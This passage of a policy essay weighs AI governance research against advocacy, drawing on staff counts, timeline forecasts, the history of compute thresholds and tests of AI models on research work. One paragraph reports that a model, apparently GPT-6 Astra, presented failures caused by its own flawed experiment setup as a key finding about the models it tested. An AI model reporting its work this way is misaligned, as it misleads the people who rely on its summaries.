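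Green-Lowe sorted people at relevant organisations by job title, using the organisations' public websites and some information from LinkedIn. Researchers, fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers. Government relations staff, communications directors and engagement specialists counted as advocates. Green-Lowe split managers and support staff between the two groups, and left out government employees, most professors, technical safety researchers and people who work on field-building. Green-Lowe did not publish the list of names, partly because some organisations prefer to look like ordinary think tanks.

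Green-Lowe had a declared interest in the result. Most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund CAIP, which has since closed, and its staff expected to lose their jobs. But the exclusions that look most convenient made little difference to the ratio. The count left out CAIP's ten staff and 22 people at Epoch AI, which mostly studies trends in AI capabilities. Adding Epoch's staff to the researchers and CAIP's to the advocates would give a ratio of 3.4.

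Relying on job titles is a bigger problem, because a policy analyst at a think tank may spend a good part of the week briefing congressional staff. Green-Lowe accounted for this by assuming that researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals, and still got a research-to-advocacy ratio of nearly three to one. If they spent 30% of their time on it and did it as well as professionals, the ratio would be about 1.2 to one. Websites don't show how people spend their time, so it's unclear from the count which assumptions are closer to the truth.

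Green-Lowe also argued that the imbalance wastes researchers' work. In Green-Lowe's analogy, a crew of 1,000 builders should spare one person to survey the land because better plans help all the others, but a crew of two should not because only one builder would be left to use the plans. Research likewise helps policy by making advocates more effective, and there are too few advocates for it to help. Green-Lowe ranked work by its distance from the goal of changing AI companies' incentives, with lawmakers and regulators at level 0, advocates at level 1, people who draft bills at level 2, commentary on proposals at level 3 and general theory at level 4. A platform is one step further from that goal than the people who use it.

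A simple formula captures the argument. Let *A* be the number of advocates and *R* the number of researchers, and suppose that each researcher raises what every advocate achieves by a fraction *g*. Together they achieve

*A* × (1 + *gR*).

One more advocate adds 1 + *gR*, and one more researcher adds *gA*. If existing research has doubled what advocates achieve, then *gR* = 1. With Green-Lowe's numbers, another advocate then adds 2 and another researcher adds about 0.28, so the advocate is worth about seven researchers. Better research, meaning a larger *g*, narrows the gap, but the advocate is always worth more than *R*/*A*, or 3.6, researchers.

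In this model, a platform does better than one more researcher because it can help every researcher. If it made everyone's research 5% more useful, it would add 0.05 × *gR* × *A*, or about 2.8, the same as adding 1.4 advocates. So even if advocates are scarce, a platform that one person can run might be worth funding. If it needs two people, funding two advocates instead would do more good.

The model favors advocates by assuming that the hundredth achieves as much as the first. Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional staffer may have only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Extra advocates may get staffers to spend more time on the subject, but they may also compete for the same half hour, in which case what they bring to the meeting matters more. The model also assumes that research affects policy only through advocates. Dafoe's well-placed advisers, who can use a memo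 in a meeting the next day, are an exception.

### Why duplication can help

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, executive director of CeSIA, made a broader case for advocacy in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, published on 11 July 2026. Segerie also has a stake in the argument, since CeSIA does this kind of advocacy, and tells readers to discount the essay's claims accordingly.

Segerie argues that governments and companies aren't using the ideas they already have. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is cheap and well understood, and it makes the ingredients of a dangerous virus harder to buy. The measure appeared in the US government's AI Action Plan but was still not mandatory. Companies are slow too. In 2024 SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied the industry's best existing practices would have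 scored 59%.

Gaining those extra 24 points would need no new research. The other 41 are for things that no company was doing well, and the ratings don't show whether companies lacked the knowledge or the will. One commenter doubted that existing best practices would be enough. Segerie replied that applying them is also how people would learn whether they are enough, because incident reports and outside testing produce the missing evidence.

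On this account, political will is low because few officials have had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission staff in 2023. Industry had 84, civil society 12 and academics one. Segerie also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found that only one used the word "takeover". That search was too narrow. A commenter who had an AI model read the submissions found 108, or 7%, that raised loss of control or similar concerns. Segerie then reread the most relevant ones and found about nine that discussed human extinction or permanent disempowerment, so such discussion was still rare.

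One conversation is probably not enough to change an official's mind. Segerie cites an experiment by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities, may do no better. Officials change their minds after hearing the same thing from several independent people, so Segerie wants funders to stop rejecting governance projects for being redundant.

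This is awkward for a shared platform, since avoiding duplicated effort was one of TAIGA's six aims. If three groups preparing to tell a regulator that AI companies need third-party compliance reviews discover each other's plans on a platform, two of them might sensibly move to other subjects. That saves months of work, but the regulator hears the argument once instead of three times.

The groups could avoid this by sharing the analysis and still making separate submissions. But if all three rely on one memo, the regulator is hearing one opinion three times, and may feel misled if it finds out. It would be better for each group to check the memo independently before endorsing it. This takes longer than endorsing it unchecked, but less time than writing three memos. The evidence for repetition is also weaker for officials, because the doorstep experiment tested members of the public and the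 claim about officials depends mostly on Segerie's experience of meeting them.

Advocates have had some results. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules on superintelligence, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 had supported its campaign by February 2026. Segerie reports that 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches humans at most tasks, up from a handful in early 2023. But Segerie counts only about three who push for safety even when it puts them at some disadvantage. AI became much more capable over the same period, so advocates can't take credit for all of the growth in lawmakers' interest. Passing a law also takes much more than lawmakers' support for a campaign.

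Segerie would like the field to have as many advocates as researchers, or even three times as many. By Green-Lowe's count, reaching equal numbers in the United States would mean moving about 73 people from research to advocacy. But Segerie isn't against research or coordination, and several items on the essay's wish list are shared infrastructure. One is a library of safety techniques that any AI company could install. More than a year after Anthropic published a method for blocking dangerous requests, no ready-made version existed, so small teams at different companies were each rebuilding it. Segerie also wants advocates to agree on a few common demands, as the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons did.

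Advocates could use a research archive of their own. A professional policy advocate who commented on the essay recalled that corporate lobbyists had an enormous amount of data about their audiences, and warned that the wrong message can do harm. The commenter described a Social Change Lab trial, with about 3,500 participants, that tested how reading about eleven possible harms from AI affected people's willingness to act. Job loss was the harm people mentioned most readily, but reading about it was among the least effective at getting them to act. A small advocacy group is unlikely to run such a trial itself, so it would gain a lot from seeing someone else's results.

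A platform that only saves researchers time may become less valuable even if it works. Segerie expects AI to speed up research much more than it speeds up agreement between people. If so, advocates' work will account for a larger share of the delay.

### Concepts that nobody has built

Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, says a lack of concepts is a deeper problem than a lack of political will. The comparison is with nuclear strategy. In the late 1940s, Americans had a new weapon but no theory of how to live with it. Over about fifteen years, researchers at and around the RAND Corporation developed ideas such as second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack) and crisis stability (a situation in which neither side gains by attacking first). Negotiators could use these ideas to ask whether a proposed limit on missiles would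 make a surprise attack more or less tempting.

AI governance has no equivalent. It is unclear what stability would mean when a company or a state can copy an AI system within hours and rivals can't easily see how capable it is. The scholars at Wallsten's proposed institute would work on such questions for a decade or more. They would study whether partial verification, such as monitoring chips and electricity use, could support an agreement when nobody can inspect a model's training directly. They would also study when rules backfire, as export controls may if they push a rival to develop its own chips.

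Wallsten acknowledges RAND's shortcomings. Its analysts assumed that people behave rationally and predictably, which contributed to disastrous misjudgements in Vietnam. They had great influence without democratic oversight, and they failed to account in their theories for how often soldiers had accidents with weapons. The mathematics of the time mostly dealt with two players, which suited the Cold War, but AI involves dozens of governments and thousands of companies. Nobody can know whether the same ideas would have emerged without RAND.

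There is good evidence that some important knowledge is missing. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the latest *International AI Safety Report* could not establish whether the frameworks reduce risk. An official deciding whether to make such frameworks compulsory needs to know this, and more advocates wouldn't answer the question.

It is less clear that missing concepts explain the political failures Wallsten lists. California's governor vetoed a safety bill, a new president revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and the US and UK refused to sign the Paris declaration for opposite reasons. These look more like disagreements about how much regulation is desirable, though better vocabulary might have helped. DNA screening is harder for Wallsten to explain, because governments still haven't required it even though everyone involved knows what it means.

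Waiting for better theory is also politically risky. Wallsten cites work by Steven Callander that describes regulation of a new industry as a race, in which policymakers try to learn about the industry before it gains the power to shape its own rules. Wallsten takes this as a reason to start the research soon, but it is equally a reason to pass imperfect rules before the research is finished. The wait might be long. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Wallsten thinks was built on RAND's ideas, came twenty years after RAND became independent.

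If Wallsten is right, a general platform for the whole field would help little at first. The institute would depend on a few excellent people working near each other. Wallsten cites a study of six interdisciplinary research centres, most of which turned out to be groups of loosely connected individuals, even though they had enough money and their researchers wanted to work together. An online platform would connect people more loosely still. More modestly, it could sort existing work by what researchers mean by "AI safety", which would reduce the confusion without waiting for a new theory. It would also help spread useful concepts once somebody had developed them.

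### The details that officials need

Green-Lowe's own list of neglected policies is some of the best evidence that research still matters. It contains eleven "orphaned" ideas that people have proposed but nobody has turned into something a decision-maker could adopt.

| Policy | What Green-Lowe found missing | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies promise to share extreme profits from AI | Wording for a company's charter | Drafting |
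| Competitors may discuss safety standards without antitrust risk | A waiver for the Justice Department to sign | Drafting |
| Strict liability for harm done by AI | A bill for each state | Drafting |
| Visas for AI researchers | Who should qualify, and under what programme | Research and drafting |
| Compulsory insurance | Minimum cover, deductibles and exclusions | Research |
| Public grants for safety research | How much money researchers could use well | Research |
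| International hotline for AI crises | Who answers it, and for which incidents | Research |
| Monitoring of advanced chips | Cost and development time of the technology | Research |
| Ban on some autonomous weapons | Treaty text and a sound technical limit | Research and drafting |
| Industry safety standards | Checklists and scorecards for compliance | Drafting |
| Outside researchers' access to AI models | Who gets access, and how much | Research and drafting |

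Most of these policies require some research before anyone can draft them. An insurance requirement, for example, has to specify an amount, and CAIP never settled on one. So the list is a strong criticism of general papers about whether insurance is a good idea, but it also shows a need for more work by people who understand insurance.

A commenter replied that the field should propose far more policies than it drafts and discard ideas at each stage, because a few policies probably account for most of the possible benefit and some that look promising turn out to be impractical or harmful. The commenter thought only three of the eleven were clearly good and important: the antitrust waiver, the hotline and chip monitoring. Green-Lowe accepted that the field might propose five or ten times as many ideas as it drafts, but not that it should spend five or ten times as long proposing as drafting.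 Proposing an idea takes an afternoon, while drafting a bill takes months, so even a field that discards most of its ideas should spend much of its time drafting.

Despite their differences, Green-Lowe and the commenter agree that somebody has to compare the ideas, choose a few and develop them, and neither knew of an organisation that did this. A shared platform could show this gap by recording how far each proposal has got, what work remains and who has agreed to do it. That record would help a drafter more than another hundred papers would.

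A shared platform could also store what people learn while drafting legislation. When CAIP wrote its model bill, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the proposed new office. CAIP asked people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which seemed a likely choice, and learned that the institute doesn't regulate and didn't want to enforce safety rules. Green-Lowe pointed out that a literature review would not have revealed this. A two-line note on the platform would keep the next drafter from pursuing the same option, provided that drafters and advocates could join.

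The need for detail should grow as officials become more worried. In a forum comment, Segerie quotes another author's observation that officials almost always ask next what the visitor proposes to do, rather than whether the problem is real. A contributor to *Our current big stupid*, a discussion of how to prepare for much wider agreement about AI risk, says there are few serious conversations about what policy should look like in that case. Much of the field works on ideas that are already politically acceptable, so it could have no plan ready if opinion shifts.

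Segerie replies that having a plan isn't enough, because in a crisis officials use plans that already have supporters and come from people they trust. This is probably true, but CeSIA's own experience shows that preparation matters too. When Anthropic's Mythos model made governments pay attention to AI and cyberattacks, Segerie's team tried to use that attention but was too slow.

Details can also determine how much good a policy does. Segerie's essay originally used estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. Greenblatt commented that the reduction would be much smaller and would depend heavily on how well governments carried out the agreement. The revised figure was 19%. These are one forecaster's guesses, but they imply that an agreement backed by political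 will alone can do much less than its supporters hope.

The disagreement is easiest to test on verification. Segerie thinks basic methods for checking compliance with an AI treaty are already good enough to start with. Wallsten describes them as proposals that nobody has validated. A government or research group could implement one of these methods and have another team try to evade it. If that team kept succeeding, more lobbying for a treaty would not fix the problem.

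Europe already needs detailed research. Enforcement of the EU's code of practice was due to begin on 2 August 2026. Segerie, who thinks research in general gets too much money, called for urgent work on how the EU's AI Office should judge companies' risk models and what changes it should ask for. A platform that helped specialists doing this work share methods would serve a regulator that had already decided to act, so advocates would not need to find a sponsor for it first.

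### What officials do with evidence

All these arguments rely on assumptions about how officials use research, and two groups of economists have tested some of those assumptions outside AI. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with the association of Brazil's municipalities, which holds a large convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters, which are cheap and easy to send, get more taxpayers to pay.

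About 38% of the invited mayors attended, or about 334. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were sending reminders. In the control group 32% were, and attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points. This means roughly 33 municipalities adopted the policy because their mayors attended a single 45-minute session.

The research had long been available, with the oldest study dating from 1996, twenty years before the convention, but many mayors lacked someone they trusted to explain it to them. That supports Green-Lowe and Segerie, although it is more encouraging about single meetings than Segerie is. It also supports the researchers' side a little, because the presenter needed something to present. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation from the same people might have worked as well without any evidence, and that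 the session may only have reminded mayors to think about unpaid taxes.

A separate experiment measured how much officials care about the quality of research. In it, 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, were offered the results of studies of programmes for young children. They were willing to give up the equivalent of about $36 from an experimental budget to see a result. On average they changed their beliefs after seeing one, though about a quarter did not. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but by less than a standard model of learning implies. A study from Colombia had nearly 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica. Under the model, it deserved nearly 11 times as much weight relative to what the officials already believed, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much.

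A platform that makes research more reliable may therefore improve officials' decisions less than its builder expects, because many readers won't notice the difference. The improvement still matters if it changes which proposal reaches officials.

Evidence had even less influence in American cities. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes in how governments communicate, such as a new version of a letter. The cities already knew about this evidence because they had helped to produce it, but they adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases.

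The strength of the results barely predicted which changes the cities kept. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024) quotes the paper's finding that they adopted 25% of the changes that had appeared to make things worse. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a letter or message that the city already sent. In an account published by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2023), the research team puts adoption at 67% when the change was part of an existing process. The rate for new communications must have been well below 27%.

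Cost doesn't seem to explain this. In the 2022 version of the study, DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send. They think the main reason is inertia. A city that sends a tax letter every year will send the new version next year unless somebody changes it back, but a new letter needs someone to take responsibility for it. The researchers also asked experts and practitioners to predict the results, and both groups expected evidence to matter more than it did. The gap is large enough to take seriously, although with only 73 trials the study could have missed a modest effect of evidence, and the cities did not choose at random which changes to attach to existing letters.

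Reminder letters are cheap, easy to test and have no powerful opponents, whereas an AI company may spend heavily to defeat a licensing bill whose benefits nobody can measure in advance. Both experiments therefore probably make getting research into policy look easier than it would be for AI. The lesson about existing processes may apply better to AI, because regulators also have forms, reviews and codes that they update routinely.

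This suggests that a platform's builder should add some information that researchers rarely collect. A database of AI laws could show when each rule is due for review, which office will revise it and what that office has asked for. Someone who wants companies to report AI accidents could then look for an existing reporting form to amend before proposing a new agency. The evidence from the cities suggests that amending the form would have a much better chance of adoption, even if the research behind both proposals were identical.

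## How much time is left, and when the work must be ready

If an office revises its accident-reporting form every three years, a suggested question that arrives a month late can't be used until the next revision, nearly three years later. If transformative AI arrives before then, the suggestion will have been useless. The value of a platform therefore depends heavily on dates its builder doesn't set, above all the date transformative AI arrives. The same platform, at the same cost, could be an excellent investment if that date is 2050 and nearly worthless if it is 2027.

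### What to do early and what to do late

In his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work to reduce threats such as human extinction does the most good. His argument for waiting is that people can see less clearly what will be useful the further ahead they look. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe may learn at the end that AI was not the biggest danger, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that it would have been better to work on regulation. If they had started later, they would have known more about which work to choose.

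Other work is worth more the earlier it happens. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, finding out in the first year saves more work than finding out in the tenth. Training is useful for longer when it comes at the start of a career. Making an organisation less likely to collapse helps it in every later year, and this was the improvement TAIGA most needed. Ord estimates that an early hour of recruitment could produce a hundred later hours of work, although growth levels off once the most interested people have joined.

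The last reason to start early is serial work, whose steps must be done in order however many researchers are hired. For example, somebody has to estimate how much damage an AI system could do before anyone can set the minimum cover for compulsory insurance, and insurers need to know that minimum before they can price a policy. Ord was least sure of this factor, because the business examples seemed to involve delays of a couple of years at most. A delay of that length mattered little in 2014, when Ord was working with a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, but it matters a lot if only a couple of years remain.

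Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on growth or direction has ten times as much. Based on these guesses, he advised favouring growth, training and direction over the next decade and leaving most specific research until afterwards. That decade ended in 2024, so his argument would now favour specific research more than it did, even if nobody had changed their forecasts since.

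A platform that introduces newcomers to the literature does work that Ord wanted done early, which supports Clarke's doubt about growing the field slowly when time is short. But a platform can also shorten work that must be done in sequence, for example by passing a damage estimate to the person drafting the insurance rule on the day the estimate is finished. That is still useful when little time is left.

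### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts in late 2026 differ by more than twenty years. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that an AI company would choose to keep over all its human researchers, even if they were the best team in the world. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

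The most distant forecast comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | An AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI ones | Median mid-2028 |
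| LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | AGI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
| *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

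Different definitions can't explain the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project, since the group with the earlier date has, if anything, the more demanding definition. Timing explains some of it, because the panel answered about six months before the evidence that most influenced Lifland and colleagues appeared. Lifland and colleagues also used several methods, which gave dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. The range is narrow, but most of the methods extend recent trends and would be wrong if those trends broke.

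The group's forecasts have also moved quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts only slightly. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group thought 2027 likely.

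Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. This is a good reason to doubt a date as late as 2050, but 18 months of forecasts can't show who is right about the next 24 years.

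A funder can consider several possible arrival dates. Suppose a platform takes a year to build and another year to fill with useful material, so that a project starting in December 2026 becomes useful at the end of 2028. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, the platform has no useful years. If it arrives at the end of 2030, the platform has two, and if it arrives in 2050, about 22. A funder who gives even odds to 2027 and 2050 would calculate an average of 11 useful years, but all of them come from the 2050 case, where the work is not very urgent. Arguing for a new platform because time is short is therefore partly self-defeating, since less time also means fewer useful years. The argument works better for extending a collection that people already use.

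### How fast the models are improving

The evidence that moved the AI Futures Project came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It ruled out faster growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) as the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

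The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Still, METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and many forecasters had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

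A doubled pace implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) A model's capabilities depend on training compute and on methods, so if compute grows as before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If these matter equally, speeding up labour alone speeds up improvement in methods only by the square root of that amount, so labour must have sped up four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

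Progress at a constant pace twice as fast as before would not reconcile the forecasts. If the LEAP panel had assumed the old pace, doubling it would cut the panel's remaining 24 years to 12 and give a date of 2038. Reaching 2027 would require progress to keep accelerating, with better AI speeding up the research that produces still better AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this over the next year. Nobody knows whether one will appear later, though that is probably the most important question for a funder of slow infrastructure.

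Faster AI progress also makes governance research go out of date sooner. If models improve twice as fast, a memo that relies on what they could do when it was written becomes outdated about twice as quickly. An archive of such memos needs dates, corrections and someone to remove old advice more than it needs new memos.

### How compute thresholds became law

The arrival of transformative AI is the final deadline for governance work, but particular decisions have earlier deadlines. The history of compute thresholds shows how much earlier. A compute threshold is a rule that applies to an AI model only if its training took more than a certain number of calculations. Regulators like it because a company can estimate that number before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

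The research behind it built up over about five years. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues compiled a record going back to the 1950s. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit described how governments could verify rules on large training runs by monitoring chips. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. Wallsten calls it a leading synthesis and summarises its proposals as evaluations, incident reporting and risk management for the organisations that train the most capable models. The paper also mentioned 10²⁶ operations as an example of a simple cut-off for deciding which models to cover.

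On 30 October 2023, less than four months later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies to tell the government about models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting the information. In December, EU negotiators agreed that their AI Act would presume a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for such models began to apply a year later.

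President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it, so the rule lasted for less time than the research had taken to accumulate. By then California's governor had also vetoed SB 1047, a state bill with the same threshold. But the threshold stayed in use because drafters elsewhere could copy it. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, a narrower law that again used 10²⁶, and in December New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which also covers the largest models.

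It is unclear how much of this was due to *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper came first and named the figure, and some of its authors worked at organisations that officials were already consulting. But 10²⁶ was also an obvious choice. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the leading model of the time, was about 2 × 10²⁵, so anyone who wanted a round number just above every existing model would have chosen the same one. The paper didn't settle the matter in the EU, which picked a figure ten times lower, low enough to cover GPT-4.

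Publication dates can also mislead. On 20 October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud computing companies check who their customers are. The executive order issued ten days later included a similar measure for foreign customers. A long executive order takes more than ten days to draft, so officials had either heard the idea earlier, in a draft or a meeting, or got it from somebody else. The published papers can't show which.

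It is safer to conclude that several years of measurement made it possible to write a compute threshold. Without a record of how much compute earlier models had used, an official could not have known whether 10²⁶ would cover every developer or none. This is a reasonable case for shared data, whichever paper an official read. It also fits Ord's account of serial work. The last step took four months because other people had spent five years on the earlier ones.

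Companies can drop policies just as fast. Wallsten reports that in February 2026 Anthropic, citing competitive pressure, removed a categorical promise from its safety policy. The company had promised not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards. A researcher who had spent a year working out how to verify that promise would have had to find a new use for the work.

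### Policy windows and the race with industry

A policy window is a limited period in which outside advice can affect a decision. The political scientist John Kingdon, who popularised the term in the 1980s, argued that a window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI a problem that politicians had to discuss. The proposals on compute were nearly ready, and the White House wanted to act. After the 2024 election the politics changed and the federal window for that approach closed, although the problem and the proposals had changed little.

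The compute cases give rough figures for how far ahead of the deadline the work has to be finished. The first company reports under Biden's order were due about seven months after *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared. California's SB 53 took about a year from its introduction to the day it came into force. In the EU, it was 32 months from the agreement on the threshold to the date in August 2026 when the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin. If other decisions took equally long, a proposal would have to be ready by these dates:

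| Route | Time needed | If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027 | If it arrives at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 7 months | May 2027 | May 2030 |
| State law | 12 months | December 2026 | December 2029 |
| EU law | 32 months | April 2025 | April 2028 |

These dates are optimistic because all three measures were adopted. The California figure leaves out the same senator's earlier, vetoed bill, which took most of a year, and the EU had proposed its AI law in 2021, long before anyone added the threshold. Someone who takes the 2027 forecasts seriously should therefore expect new research to matter mainly through executive action, decisions inside companies, and how officials apply existing laws. A platform still recruiting members in 2027 would be too late to influence even those.

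Waiting for better knowledge can also make a rule harder to pass. Wallsten, drawing on Callander, describes a race in which the industry gains political power while policymakers are still learning. As an illustration (the numbers are not Callander's), suppose that policymakers' chance of knowing enough to write a good rule rises evenly from zero to 100% over ten years, while their chance of passing it over the industry's objections falls evenly from 100% to zero. The chance of doing both peaks at 25% after five years. After eight years it is down to 16%, even though policymakers know far more by then. If research gives them one year's worth of knowledge at the start, the peak comes half a year earlier and rises to about 30%.

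In this model, earlier research lets policymakers act sooner and makes the rule they choose more likely to be good. But this depends on policymakers learning from the research. If only researchers learn from a platform, the industry's power keeps growing while officials know as little as before. Companies can also read whatever a public platform publishes, and they have more staff to use it.

Wallsten, who wants a research programme lasting a decade or more, warns of the opposite mistake. In a fast-moving industry, a premature rule can push investment and talent onto an unproductive path that is hard to leave. Compute thresholds could have some of this effect, since a company can avoid a fixed threshold by getting the same capability from less training compute. But a threshold is fairly easy to amend, and the AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold without a new law. When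 the choice is between acting early and knowing more, research on how to write rules that officials can revise is probably more useful than another attempt to find the right threshold.

### Whether AI tools already do the job

How useful a platform is for finding and summarising published work depends on how well AI models already do this. Epoch AI has tested models on work from its own office, which is a better comparison than most benchmarks because Epoch's staff, like governance researchers, read sources, analyse data and write for policymakers. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best two models met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a task with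 a score of 65% has still failed, because somebody has to find and fix the mistakes.

In one of those mistakes, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone relying only on its finished summary would have no way to tell that the experiment's setup had caused them.

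A second round followed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

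If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 percentage points in about a month. A platform that opens in 2028 will compete with that year's tools, so its builder shouldn't plan around the faults of current ones. Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from the tests because a model usually gets it right the first time. Models do best at fairly well-defined tasks like this, and finding and sorting public documents is another, so a new index of published papers is hard to justify. AGORA has a stronger case because people check its labels, but a model could probably draft each label and leave the doubtful ones to the annotators.

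An archive of private drafts could become more useful as AI models improve, because a member could ask a model about the whole collection instead of reading forty documents. The models can't otherwise access these drafts. But someone who agreed to let 120 colleagues read a draft on how to regulate AI companies did not agree to send it to one of those companies' models. The archive could ask each author for permission, or it could run a downloadable model on its own computers, though that model would probably be somewhat weaker.

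Trust is harder to automate. Researchers learn whom to trust with a draft by working together, and an official called by a stranger wants to know who will answer for the advice if it turns out to be wrong. AI tools may make this judgement scarcer, since anyone can now produce a plausible policy memo in an afternoon and readers need some other reason to choose one over another. Building trust is also serial work in Ord's sense, because people have to deal with each other several times before relying on one another, and better software does little to speed up that process. A platform that starts with a group who already exchange drafts can skip most of the wait.

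## A worked estimate of the time a platform gains

Nobody has measured how much time a research platform saves, but a funder can work out how much it would have to save to be worth its cost. The calculation needs about ten numbers. Only the number of users, which Corfield reported as 120 a month for TAIGA, comes from a real platform. The others are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own.

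| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 120 | Reported for TAIGA |
| Net hours each user saves a month | 2 | Illustrative |
| Yearly cost of the platform | $125,000 | Illustrative, similar to past infrastructure grants |
| Value of an hour of a researcher's time | $60 | Illustrative |
| Length of a project | 12 months | Illustrative |
| Share of a project that the platform makes faster | 30% | Illustrative |
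| How much faster that share becomes | 1.2 times | Illustrative |
| Projects a year | 40, or one for every three users | Illustrative |
| Policy windows | One a year | Illustrative |
| Chance that a decision-maker uses a project's results | 10% | Illustrative |
| Share of the resulting changes that last | Half | Illustrative |

### Hours

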